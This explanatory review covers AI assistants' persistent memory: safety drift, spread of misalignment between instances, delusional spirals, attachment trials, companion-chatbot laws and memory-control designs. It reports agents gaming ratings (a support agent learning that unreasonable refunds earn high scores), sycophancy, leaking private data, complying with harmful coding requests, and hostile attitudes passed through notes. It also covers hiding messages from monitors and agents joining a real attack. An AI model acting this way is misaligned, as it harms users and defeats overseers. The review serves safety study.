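The experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues on self-spreading text provide a little evidence here. The researchers searched for versions that spread well, and ordinary notes go through no such search, which supports the commenter's view. But the experiments tested messages that contained a request to copy them, and an agent with its own goal could adapt its message to its readers.

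In 2025, Mallen called the risk of misalignment spreading during deployment "currently speculative". A year later, in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, he judged it the most plausible way for AI systems to become consistently hostile to their developers in the near future, though still quite unlikely with the models of the time. One reason is that a hostile motive might not appear until the model was in use, so it would not have to survive training or go undetected in testing.

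### The same requests with a fuller memory

An agent may make more mistakes each month because its work is getting harder, so a rising count isn't enough to show drift. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, illustrate this with 1,867 emails from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, covering 20 months as the company headed for collapse. The number of unsafe replies kept rising both for an agent with memory and for one without, as the emails became more frequent and more sensitive.

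The researchers therefore held the requests fixed and changed only the memory. They gave an agent the first 200 interactions in a series, froze its memory, and tested it on 40 requests without letting it save anything from the test. Then they reset it and did the same with the first 400 interactions, and so on. The same model also answered each request with no memory. Let $U(x, \ell)$ be 1 if the answer to request $x$ after $\ell$ interactions was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the researchers could trace the unsafe part to something the agent had retrieved. Otherwise it is 0. The rate of violations caused by memory is then

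$$q(\ell) = \frac{1}{40}\sum_x U(x, \ell)$$

The experiments tested eight memory designs on two invented offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, and on Enron mailboxes. In the invented offices, $q$ rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 for designs that search the whole history for material related to the request. It stayed roughly flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2, for a design that favours recent material. Rates were lower on the Enron emails but followed the same pattern.

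No attacker was involved, and often the agent had stored nothing false. In one of the paper's examples, a medical assistant includes notes about one diabetic patient's treatment in a reply to another diabetic patient. In another, a summary combines two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range for European staff. When a third employee asks what to expect, the assistant promises £20,000.

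The absolute rates are too high to apply to ordinary use, partly because the main test used requests that had already caused a failure in a pilot run. A random sample showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The language model that judged the answers was also too strict. In a check of 855 pairs of answers, it flagged 161 violations caused by memory, and a human annotator agreed with only 81.

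Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors can't explain the rise, because those errors don't depend on how much the assistant has stored. That is doubtful for at least one kind of error. The judge sometimes counted it as a leak when the assistant told a student about his own record, which an assistant can do from memory only after the record is stored. But this kind accounted for 26 of 159 disagreements, and the rise also appeared on the Enron emails, where the judge made very few mistakes.

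To test whether order mattered, the researchers shuffled the interactions before building the memory. The rates still rose with the size of the store, although one design that arranges memories in a tree did much better after a full shuffle. So the main cause was the amount of material, rather than one experience leading to another. That makes these results weak evidence for Herd's argument, in which an agent draws a conclusion and then acts differently because of it. Here the agent seems to have become more likely to retrieve the wrong memory as the store grew.

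A separate test on OpenClaw and a similar program, SecLaw, comes closer to measuring a change in habits. The agent had its own note on how to do a routine job, such as checking whether a service is running, and following the note carelessly would expose a password. The researchers surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless records of developers' work, and used the note alone as the baseline rather than an empty memory. Software searched the agent's output for the password, so this test needed no judge.

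In all seven combinations of model and program, the agents exposed more passwords as the extra records grew. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse fastest, and Claude Opus 4.6 changed least. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10 percent in OpenClaw but reached 30 percent in SecLaw. No agent pointed out the danger. The test had only 20 jobs, so each job accounts for five percentage points and small differences between models mean little.

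The paper suggests that a long memory may draw the model's attention away from safety instructions, or that constant mention of settings and services may make handling passwords seem routine. Records about gardening would have helped distinguish these explanations, because they would take up just as much attention without making password handling seem routine.

### Agents that learn from their own successes

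Some agents save lessons from finished tasks to do better on later ones. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether this also makes the agents less safe. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on a standard set of software problems for three rounds and summarize the strategies it had used. Then they asked it to write harmful programs, first without memory and then with the strategies in its context. In a third condition, they told it to treat its memories as reference material and make its own decision.

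| | No memory | Saved strategies | Saved strategies and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused the request** | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| **Carried out the harmful request** | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

This is a very large change to come from memories of ordinary programming work. But the baseline was an empty context, so it isn't clear that the agent's experience was responsible. Any text full of advice on solving coding problems might lead a model to treat the next request as another problem to solve. A general programming guide of the same length would have been a useful control, like the unrelated conversations Jain and colleagues used in their study of sycophancy.

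The same paper describes agents that learn the wrong lesson from good ratings. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback on them. In one, a medical assistant has earned good ratings by reassuring anxious people. When a user reports being shot, the assistant reassures them and suggests deep breathing. With such records, leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that went against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60 percent of cases. Without memory, none of the seven models gave an unsafe answer. The instruction to treat memories as reference material lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 71.8 to 51.4 percent.

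The researchers wrote those records themselves, so the cases show how models use a misleading history but not how often agents build one up. In one longer simulation, a customer-service agent built its own history by dealing with simulated users for 100 rounds. The researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. At some point in the previous ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and afterwards it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings.

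This matches Herd's argument better, since the agent formed a new belief from experience and then acted on it without any change to its weights. It also suggests that drift doesn't have to be gradual. Safety did decline gradually when Shao and colleagues let models train on their own output, but that process changes the weights. The evidence is limited to one simulated scenario with an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, and ten test requests at a time.

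### Notes from overworked agents

Mallen's argument requires an attitude to pass from one instance to the next through notes. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (2026) describes an experiment on this. In 3,680 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each played a worker who had to summarize a technical document. Half the agents got clear feedback and quick approval, while a manager rejected the other half's adequate work five or six times without saying what was wrong with it. The researchers also varied the pay, how polite the manager was and the threat of replacement. Afterwards the agents filled in a survey of political attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7.

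Agents that had done the repetitive work were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system they worked in. The shift was about 0.1 to 0.3 points, or 2 to 5 percent of the scale. Pay and treatment made little difference. For Sonnet, the shift was 0.6 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium to large effect. A shift that is small in points can be large in standard deviations if a model's answers vary little between sessions.

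So far nothing had lasted beyond a session. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, the researchers asked agents to write a note for a future instance that would work in a different setting. In one note, a Gemini agent advised its reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice". Few of the notes were political, though nearly all described the working conditions. New agents then read the notes and did the easy version of the job. On average, those that read notes from overworked agents still showed the shift in attitudes.

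The study compared hard work with easy work, and the write-up doesn't describe a group of successors that received no note. The researchers asked for the most important things the agent had "noticed, learned, or realized", which invites remarks about the experience. A file of practical tips for the next agent might contain far fewer such remarks. The researchers followed the attitude for only one generation of notes, so they couldn't tell whether it would grow, as Mallen's argument requires, or fade.

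The researchers say that the agents may be playing the role of a mistreated worker, and that some of the output showed awareness of being in a study. Role-play could still matter if it affected decisions about insurance claims or job applications. The experiment measured only what agents said in surveys, tweets and opinion pieces. It did not test whether overworked agents also do their jobs differently, which the researchers left to later work.

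### Has anyone seen drift in a deployed assistant?

The clearest public case of a trait spreading while a system was in use is probably xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X for a time in July 2025. Redwood Research treats this as an early example of the kind of spread it is concerned about, because Grok could then read the public posts containing the name. But xAI blamed a software update that had made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones. The change lasted less than a day and began with an error by the company, so it isn't a good example of drift through accumulated memory. The Redwood Research article also mentions that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, has sometimes seen milder cases in his work with Claude.

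Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers the risk for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company used heavily in its own work. It accepts that a model may misbehave in some situations and not others. Anthropic saw no reason to expect such behaviour to be strategic or consistent across situations, so it didn't expect serious harm from it at current levels of ability. It allowed for rare cases in which a situation that triggers bad behaviour also happens to offer a good opportunity for it. Redwood Research largely agreed, but objected that Anthropic's overall assessment assumed that the model's motives would stay as they were at release. The comparable documents that Redwood reviewed from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Meta didn't discuss the spread of bad motives during use.

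Both assessments relied on the assumption that the models were poor at carrying out long plans without getting caught. The OpenAI agents that exchanged messages through a shared board also took part in an attack on a real company in July 2026, during a security evaluation. The episode lasted days and came from a single evaluation, so it wasn't drift, but it makes the assumption about long plans harder to rely on.

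In the laboratory, stored experience has made agents less safe with no change to their weights, and in one simulation an agent learned a harmful rule from its own work. None of the studies discussed here compared a commercial assistant's answers to real users over months with those of the same model without memory. Nobody has yet shown an agent changing its view of something as basic as who counts as a person and then acting on the new view for months, or a rare motive becoming more common from one generation of notes to the next.

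## What changes when an assistant remembers a relationship?

Suppose a woman talks to an assistant every night about her father's illness. She has to explain the illness each time unless the assistant has memory, in which case it may open by asking how Tuesday's scan went. People make three separate claims about what this changes: that she feels known, that she becomes attached to the assistant or dependent on it, and that the assistant comes to have a stake in the relationship.

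Users' ratings can show whether they feel known by an assistant. Attachment is partly visible in behaviour, such as whether users are upset when they lose access. To show that memory caused the attachment, researchers have to compare these users with similar people who used the same assistant without memory. Users' feelings can't establish that the assistant has a stake in the relationship, and neither can its declarations of affection, which a model can produce by imitating its training data.

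Attachment is hard to measure even with a questionnaire. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), 45 participants reported increased attachment to AI, but 21 of them disagreed that they had developed an emotional attachment.

### Reports from the spring of 2025

A delusional spiral is a long series of chats in which a user becomes increasingly certain of something false. Many people who have been through one, or watched a relative go through one, blame ChatGPT's April 2025 memory upgrade, according to Futurism. One man's wife came to believe she had found spiritual entities inside ChatGPT. He compared dates with another husband in the same position, and both marriages had begun to break down after the upgrade. Chad Nicholls, an entrepreneur and machine learning researcher, had told ChatGPT about his childhood in an abusive religious community.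 During an obsession that lasted about six months, he says, the chatbot took on a religious tone and kept returning to painful moments from his youth.

In one lawsuit, the family of Austin Gordon, a Colorado man who died by suicide, argues that OpenAI used stored information to create deeper intimacy. Logs of his last conversation show ChatGPT referring to earlier ones about his childhood. The logs are better evidence than timing alone because they show that earlier conversations affected what the chatbot wrote, but they can't show what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI has defended its safety work and since retired GPT-4o.

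These people came forward because something had gone badly wrong, and they looked for a cause afterwards. In a product this large, some crises will follow a new feature by coincidence. If one user in a million had a crisis each month whatever the product's features, 300 million users would produce about 300 cases in the month after any date. At least one of the reported cases also began before the upgrade, so memory can't have started it, though it may have made it worse. Futurism's *Reality Break* describes a man named Jacquez who had already been in hospital once and says he was in active psychosis when the upgrade arrived.

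A rival explanation is the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released two weeks after the memory upgrade and withdrew within days. The company says this version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By itself, a version that was available so briefly does not explain a six-month obsession well. But less sycophantic versions of GPT-4o could still do harm, and OpenAI says its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time.

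The staggered release of the memory upgrade offers a way to separate the two, because paying subscribers got it about two months before free users. If memory was a major cause, signs of crisis should have risen more among subscribers than among free users during those months. Let $S$ be the number of crises per million subscribers and $F$ the number per million free users. The quantity of interest is

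$$(S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}) - (F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}})$$

If $S$ rose from 10 to 16 and $F$ from 5 to 7, the extra rise would be 4 per million. The test is imperfect, because subscribers probably use ChatGPT more and might react more strongly to flattery. Only OpenAI has the records to run it, and none of the published accounts includes this comparison.

### Spirals without stored memory

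A delusional spiral doesn't need persistent memory. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of the participants came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion, so the sample can show what happens during a spiral but not how common spirals are.

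*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed chat logs from 19 people to estimate how much each message endorsing a delusion raised the chance of another. In its statistical model, a message's influence halves over a fixed number of turns, called the half-life. A user's message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but its half-life was less than half a turn. The chatbot's own messages affected its later ones with a half-life of 2.5 turns, so about a quarter of the effect remained after five turns. Delusional messages often came close together, and their effects added up. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion.

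Influence over a few turns requires only the current session's transcript. However, the study wasn't an experiment, so something else, such as a change of topic, could have affected several messages in a row.

The user's own memory can carry a spiral from one session to the next. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. She could still spiral if the chatbot was sycophantic, and neither stopping the chatbot from inventing facts nor warning her about sycophancy fully prevented this. As a simpler example, suppose a user gives her theory a 1 percent chance of being true and treats every supportive reply as twice as likely if the theory is right than if it is wrong. Ten supportive replies raise her estimate to 91 percent. But if the chatbot would have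 supported any theory, those replies gave her no evidence about whether hers is true.

Persistent memory could still make this worse by making the assistant less likely to disagree. As an invented example, suppose a fresh session supports a false theory 60 percent of the time. The chance that ten fresh sessions all support it is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6 percent. If stored notes raise the rate to 95 percent, the chance that all ten support it rises to about 60 percent. Notes that keep a user's belief but drop the assistant's objection, as in the tests by Bensal and colleagues, would raise the rate.

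Some users created continuity between sessions themselves. Moore and colleagues describe people who designed rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot's memory into a new session and check that it was still the same one. One user pasted a description of the chatbot's personality into many conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot told the user that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

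The problem continued after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. *DelusionEval* (2026) built 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who had reported spirals. Current chatbots still showed behaviours linked to spirals when they continued from those histories. Since every history came from someone who had already been in a spiral, the test is better evidence of whether chatbots keep a spiral going than of whether they start one.

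### Trials that separate memory from warmth

The best evidence comes from a trial that varied memory and tone independently. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers changed the internal activity of the model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five levels of "relationship-seeking" behaviour. The warm versions joked, described feelings and claimed to have had experiences, while the cold ones were formal and distant. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations.

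The main effects on scales from 0 to 100 were:

| | Warm rather than cold | Memory rather than none |
|---|---|---|
| **Seemed to remember or personalize** | +13.2 (among people without memory) | +50.6 |
| **More like a friend than a tool** | +14.5 | +3.0 |
| **Seemed conscious** | +11.0 | +4.5 |
| **Engaging** | +7.4 | no significant effect |

People clearly noticed the memory. But some of them also had the impression that a warm chatbot with no memory remembered them, so a user can feel known by an assistant that has no record of her.

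Memory improved some ratings of the relationship, but Kirk and colleagues describe its effects as mostly null, and it made no measurable difference to participants' emotional or social health. Warmth raised every attachment rating, including sadness when the week's conversations ended (6 points) and feeling understood (10 points). The topic of conversation mattered more than memory. People who discussed emotional subjects scored 8.6 points higher on reliance on the chatbot than people who discussed politics.

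The trial can't show exactly which part of warmth produced attachment, because the warmer settings also made the model more sycophantic. It does suggest that a company worried about dependence should look at its chatbot's manner before its memory. Kirk and colleagues also found that about 23 percent of participants were sadder to stop each week even as they liked the chatbot less. There was one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 if the warm chatbot also discussed emotional subjects. They didn't calculate a figure for warmth combined with memory, the combination that companion apps offer.

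A later trial from Google DeepMind also found little effect of memory on closeness. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of past sessions in one group, a profile from a survey in another, and neither in the third. Closeness grew by about 0.15 points per session in all three groups. Memory added an estimated 0.03 points to this growth, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to about 0.09. Memory might therefore have had no effect, or it might have sped up the growth by as much as 60 percent.

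People with the memory chatbot may have revealed more about themselves. The number of personal details in their messages rose faster from day to day than in the group without memory, although they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. In a test at the end, they also accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. Both differences come from exploratory analyses, which are more likely to turn up chance results.

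On the first day, both personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them too soon, but that can't explain the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember yet. According to a footnote, the chatbot had already been instructed to personalize its replies, which is a better explanation. Jain and colleagues had suspected the same kind of instruction in their study of sycophancy.

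In a pilot, the chatbot sometimes heightened the emotion of a conversation, so the researchers afterwards told it not to. This sensibly protected participants, but it also removed a behaviour that memory might have made more harmful. The researchers didn't test memory together with sycophancy, but they recommend that someone do so.

Other trials provide context but don't isolate the effect of memory. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) compared text with two kinds of voice, and personal topics with other topics. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), only 22 percent of people assigned to a companion chatbot kept using it after the study, while 62 percent of those assigned to word games kept playing. The average user may not find a chatbot very habit-forming.

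Average results are weak evidence about rare crises. If memory caused a delusional spiral in one user in 10,000, we would expect 0.1 cases among the roughly 1,000 people who had memory in Kirk's trial. The trials are therefore evidence against the idea that memory makes most people attached, but it could still endanger a few.

### Does the assistant have a stake?

In Moore's logs, the chatbot implied that it was sentient in about a fifth of its messages. It was 3.9 times more likely to do so within three messages of a user expressing romantic interest. We would expect this from a model that follows the user's lead, so the statements are weak evidence of what it wants.

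Memory can make a chatbot's character more convincing. The summaries in Kirk's trial kept whatever the chatbot had said about its own identity, so if it told a user on Monday that it loved the sea, it could mention this again on Tuesday. Participants whose chatbot had memory rated AI as seeming more conscious, although the model's weights were the same for everyone at a given level of warmth.

Testers could check how much of the relationship is contained in the notes by giving them to a different company's model. If that model takes up the romance at once, the notes are enough to produce it. To test whether an assistant has a stake in the relationship, they would need to see whether it gives something up to keep it. For example, the woman with the sick father might ask where to find support, and the best answer might be a local group that would leave her needing the assistant less. An assistant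 that recommends good groups to strangers but steers regular users away from them would be acting as if it wanted to be needed. Even then, the cause might be training that rewarded return visits, and the result wouldn't show that losing the woman could hurt the assistant.

Chalmers defends the view that a conversation partner is tied to its memory thread. On this view, persistent memory might let a partner last beyond a single session, but that would not by itself mean that the partner cares what happens to it.

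Users' beliefs about an assistant's memory matter even if they are wrong. Many people in Moore's logs feared that a company would erase their "conscious" chatbot, and one person's fear became a belief that OpenAI was committing genocide.

### When support has to start again

An assistant has good reason to remember the woman whose father is ill. Describing his diagnosis again each night is tiring, and an assistant that doesn't know he is ill may suggest a family holiday. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) tested a chatbot for stress that remembered changes in users' bodies, measured by a wearable device. One participant liked not having to explain much about how they were feeling. A participant in the comparison group wished the chatbot could use past conversations to find patterns in their stress. Both groups wanted it to remember more of what they had said.

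What these users valued resembles what some people told Futurism about the April upgrade, that they felt deeply seen, in some cases for the first time. Feeling known can comfort one person and be part of a crisis for another. Most of the evidence of benefit concerns what people like. Memory didn't improve emotional health in Kirk's trial, but participants had assigned topics and short sessions, and someone going through months of illness in the family may gain more from continuity than a paid volunteer does.

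Taking memory away wouldn't necessarily end an attachment, since some people have kept theirs going by pasting their chatbot's personality into new sessions. It would leave users, who might be grieving or unwell, to maintain that continuity themselves.

### How the law defines a companion

Two American states include continuity in their legal definitions of a companion chatbot, in different ways. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The text published by the New York State Senate covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by doing all three of the following: "retaining information on prior interactions or user sessions", asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

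California enacted its law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The law's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs, including by "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" (ETO AGORA, *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*). It doesn't mention stored information, so Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes it as slightly broader than New York's. California exempts some voice-controlled speakers, but only if they neither sustain a relationship across interactions nor tend to provoke emotional responses, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*.

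A warm chatbot that retains nothing falls outside New York's definition, even though warmth contributed far more to attachment than memory did in Kirk's trial. California's definition might include it if a court accepted that a relationship can continue through what the user remembers. A company could also keep its chatbot's memory and still avoid New York's definition by stopping the chatbot from asking unprompted questions about feelings.

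General assistants are harder to classify. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that, unless an exemption applies, a chatbot's purpose doesn't decide whether it counts as a companion under California law. An assistant sold for office work could therefore qualify because of what it can do when someone talks to it every night about her father.

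## Can an assistant keep useful memory and still be reset and tested?

Forgetting makes an assistant easier to test, keeps faults from spreading between sessions and stops harmful patterns from building up. Memory weakens all three protections. Designers can recover part of each by restricting what an assistant stores, how long it keeps it and who can change it, but these restrictions also make the memory less useful.

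### Principles for memory that people control

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, proposed four principles for agents that keep a record of events they have taken part in:

1. People should be able to interpret the agent's memories.
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories.
3. The memories should be in a format that users can detach from the rest of the system.
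4. The agent should not be able to edit its memories.

Users can delete a memory completely only if the system stores it separately from everything else. Human memories aren't stored separately, since the memory of a single dinner may draw on many regions of the brain. Memories in a model's weights are similarly hard to separate, but a text file outside the model is easy to remove.

Interpretable memories don't have to be plain text. A household robot can't practically search years of raw video, so it would have to compress what it recorded. DeChant accepts this as long as people can still get reliable answers from the compressed record, for example about whether the robot has ever entered a neighbour's flat.

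The ban on editing protects the record from the agent itself. If an agent earns rewards for tasks its memory shows as finished, changing the memory may be easier than finishing the tasks. DeChant acknowledges some tension between this ban and letting users change memories easily. Chat products make the tension worse. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves notes on its own, and users can change its memory by asking Claude. One compromise would let the assistant add entries, including corrections, but let only the user remove the originals.

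*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence" as the safest default. The software would save little, label each entry with its source, limit where the assistant could use it, and let people review and withdraw it. Old or untrusted memories might still affect a restaurant recommendation, but they could not influence a high-impact action such as a bank transfer without a further check.

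Both works reason from known risks and report no experiments of their own.

### What filters and instructions cost

PersistBench provides some measurements. Besides the filter described earlier, in which a second language model picked the relevant memories, Pulipaka and colleagues tried a program that compared each memory with the question and dropped those below a similarity threshold. The average failure rates were:

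| | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All memories supplied** | 50% | 88% | 19–20% |
| **Similarity of at least 60 percent** | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| **Memories picked by a second model** | 31% | almost unchanged | 27% |

The strict threshold eliminated leakage by blocking nearly everything, including memories the model needed. The second model offered a better tradeoff, reducing leakage by 19 points while raising the failure rate of helpful memories by 8 points.

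The researchers also tried changing the instructions on five models while leaving all the memories in the context. Telling models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced both kinds of misuse, but also suppressed useful personalization. Telling them to personalize every answer did the opposite. The best compromise came from GEPA, a method in which a language model repeatedly revises an instruction after seeing examples of failures. The final instruction was to separate directly relevant memories from loosely relevant and irrelevant ones, and never to treat a user's opinions as facts.

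Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote an instruction from the benchmark's grading rules. Its instruction struck a good balance for leakage but a worse one than GEPA's for sycophancy. GEPA had the advantage of using the judge's explanations of actual failures, but its instruction may be partly tailored to this particular judge.

Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that instructions aren't enough, and that the most effective remedy is to avoid storing inappropriate memories or reusing them indiscriminately. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that removing hostile messages before summarizing worked much better than cleaning the summary afterwards.

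### Separate memories for separate projects

ChatGPT and Claude both let users confine memory to a project. OpenAI says that under ChatGPT's project-only setting, chats in a project can refer to one another but not to outside chats, and outside chats can't refer to them. Anthropic gives each Claude project its own memory and limits searches of old chats in the same way.

Separating memory by project restores containment, because a false or irrelevant note in one project can't affect another. If Brian Del Rosario had mentioned his divorce in a travel project with its own memory, ChatGPT could not have brought it up in chats outside that project. But users have to repeat a fact that matters in many projects, such as an allergy, in each one.

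Users also have to choose the boundaries in advance, and the worst leaks in PersistBench were between subjects that few people would put in separate projects. Memories about education and formative experiences led to failures on 61 percent of health questions, the highest rate for any pair of subjects. None of the studies discussed here tests project separation.

Anthropic has also given Claude's chats and cloud-based Cowork sessions a shared memory, so a false note from a casual chat could affect a long office task. Cowork sessions that run on the user's own computer don't use memory.

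### Readable notes and user approval

Keeping memories as readable text makes an assistant easier to test, because people can look for suspicious notes and remove them to see what changes. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research warns that this may reduce performance if other formats turn out to work better, and that a model might easily hide a message in innocent-looking text. Readable text can also mislead without any hidden message, as the bland summaries of hostile discussions showed.

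Asking users to approve each note before the software saves it would help contain planted notes, and the number of requests might be bearable. In the study by Dash and colleagues, everyone had at least 100 conversations, and the 65 people with saved entries had about 32 each. That would have meant roughly one approval for every three conversations, or fewer. A summary that the software continually rewrites would be much harder to approve piece by piece.

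User approval catches only errors that the user can recognize. A user would probably reject a note saying that she always wants files sent to a stranger. But she would accept a note recording her own mistaken belief, so approval offers little protection against sycophancy. *Hidden in Memory* comes closest to testing approval. In its poisoning experiments, strict instructions blocked most planted notes but still let users save memories by asking directly.

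People may also approve notes without reading them. Kasneci and Kasneci describe "fictional human oversight", where a person formally reviews a decision but lacks the time, evidence or authority to judge it. They suggest measuring human review partly by how many deliberately inserted errors the reviewer catches. Researchers could apply this to memory by mixing false notes into the requests that volunteers see and counting how many they reject.

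Claude has a partial form of approval for notes on sensitive subjects such as health. Users first have to allow such notes, but Claude doesn't ask permission for each one. Instead, it shows a notice whenever it saves one, so the user can review it. Older versions of the mobile app can't display the notice, so Claude doesn't save sensitive notes there.

### Expiry dates and periodic clearing

An expiry date limits how long a bad note can do harm and how large the store can grow. The right lifetime depends on the note, since a hotel booking soon stops mattering but an allergy may last for life. If every use renewed a note, the notes that affect the most answers would never expire, so it would be safer to renew a note only when the user confirms it.

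Consolidation creates another loophole, because the software can copy an old note into a new summary with a later date. If a summary draws on notes with expiry dates $e_1, \dots, e_n$, it should expire at

$$\min(e_1, \dots, e_n)$$

unless the software rewrites it without the expired material. This requires a record of which notes went into each summary.

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google deletes a user's saved activity after 18 months by default, and users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or never. These periods apply to activity records such as chats, but they can illustrate how much the retention period matters for memory notes. Suppose, as before, that each session has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a harmful note, and that a user has one session a day. The chance of having at least one harmful note in the store would level off at about 42 percent if notes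 lasted 18 months, and about 9 percent if they lasted three months.

The evidence for expiry is indirect. In experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, unsafe answers hardly increased with a memory design that favoured recent material, but favouring recent material is different from deleting older material. Neither approach can distinguish an old fact that still matters from one that doesn't.

Clearing the whole store at set intervals doesn't require anyone to recognize which notes are harmful. It also helps contain faults, stops notes from accumulating, and returns the assistant to a state that testers can examine beforehand. But the assistant then has to relearn the user's preferences. Mehri and colleagues found that most of the fall in corrections came within the first five sessions. By that measure, an assistant cleared every ten sessions would be relearning for about half of them, and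 one cleared every 100 sessions for about a twentieth.

A short list of preferences that the user writes and keeps could survive each memory reset. In the same experiments, such a list worked about as well as the agent's own notes. It would help less with a long task, because clearing the memory at the wrong moment could erase the record of what the agent has already done.

Mallen lists periodic deletion as one way to make a system more stateless, along with independent memory banks, limits on context, and some instances with no memory. These are proposals without experimental results, and none of the studies discussed here test a schedule for clearing a chat assistant's memory.

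### Sessions and reviewers without memory

A session that doesn't read or write memory has all the protections of a stateless assistant but loses the benefits of memory. ChatGPT's temporary chats worked this way in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users now choose between a personalized version, which can use existing memories, and an unpersonalized one, which doesn't. Notebookcheck found both options on a free account in Germany on 29 August 2026.

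Neither version adds to memory, but the personalized version can still repeat an error that ChatGPT has already stored. Even the unpersonalized version may use limited information from earlier chats in rare, high-risk situations. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes a regular chat that ChatGPT can use for memory.

Claude has a setting that pauses memory, which stops it from using existing memories or making new ones. Claude's incognito chats also aren't added to its memory, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. Anthropic still keeps these chats for 30 days by default. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, and OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days.

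A company could let the main assistant keep its memory and have a second instance without memory review its notes. Mallen proposes a similar check in which a copy of the model monitors the first one's actions without sharing its long-term memory. But the copy might miss a bad action because it lacked the context, and it would cost more to run because it couldn't reuse the first instance's computation.

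A reviewer would have to read the notes, so hostile text in them could affect it too. If it ran on the same weights as the assistant, it would share any faults from training. None of the studies discussed here tests a memory-free reviewer of a chat assistant's existing notes. The nearest evidence is from Xiong and colleagues, whose language-model filter for new records helped the health-records agent but not the driving agent.

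### What deleting a chat leaves behind

When a user deletes a chat, a memory that the assistant formed from it can remain:

| Kind of memory | After the user deletes the original chat |
|---|---|
| **ChatGPT's saved memories** | Stay until the user deletes them separately |
| **ChatGPT's memory drawn from chat history** | May take time to update, with no stated deadline |
| **Claude's current memory** | Stays until the user deletes it |
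| **Claude's earlier daily summary** | Drops the information within 24 hours |

Anthropic's switch to storing Claude's memory as separate entries made individual memories easier to correct, but deleting a chat no longer automatically removes the information Claude saved from it. A user who deletes a conversation about an illness may reasonably expect Claude to forget it, but if she had allowed sensitive notes, she now has to find and delete the note as well.

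OpenAI's rules include three different 30-day periods. *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that a deleted chat disappears from the user's account at once and is scheduled for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already been separated from the account or OpenAI has security or legal obligations to keep it. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. If a user turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from them for deletion within 30 days.

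Turning off ChatGPT's memory doesn't fully reset it. The old chats remain, and ChatGPT may form new memories from them if the user turns memory on again, so a false claim in an old chat could return. The "Don't mention this again" option is even weaker, because it reduces references to a fact without deleting the source.

A user can't confirm a reset by looking at ChatGPT's memory summary, because the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. Resetting Claude's memory permanently deletes all its memories, including those in projects, but a separate switch controls whether Claude can search old chats.

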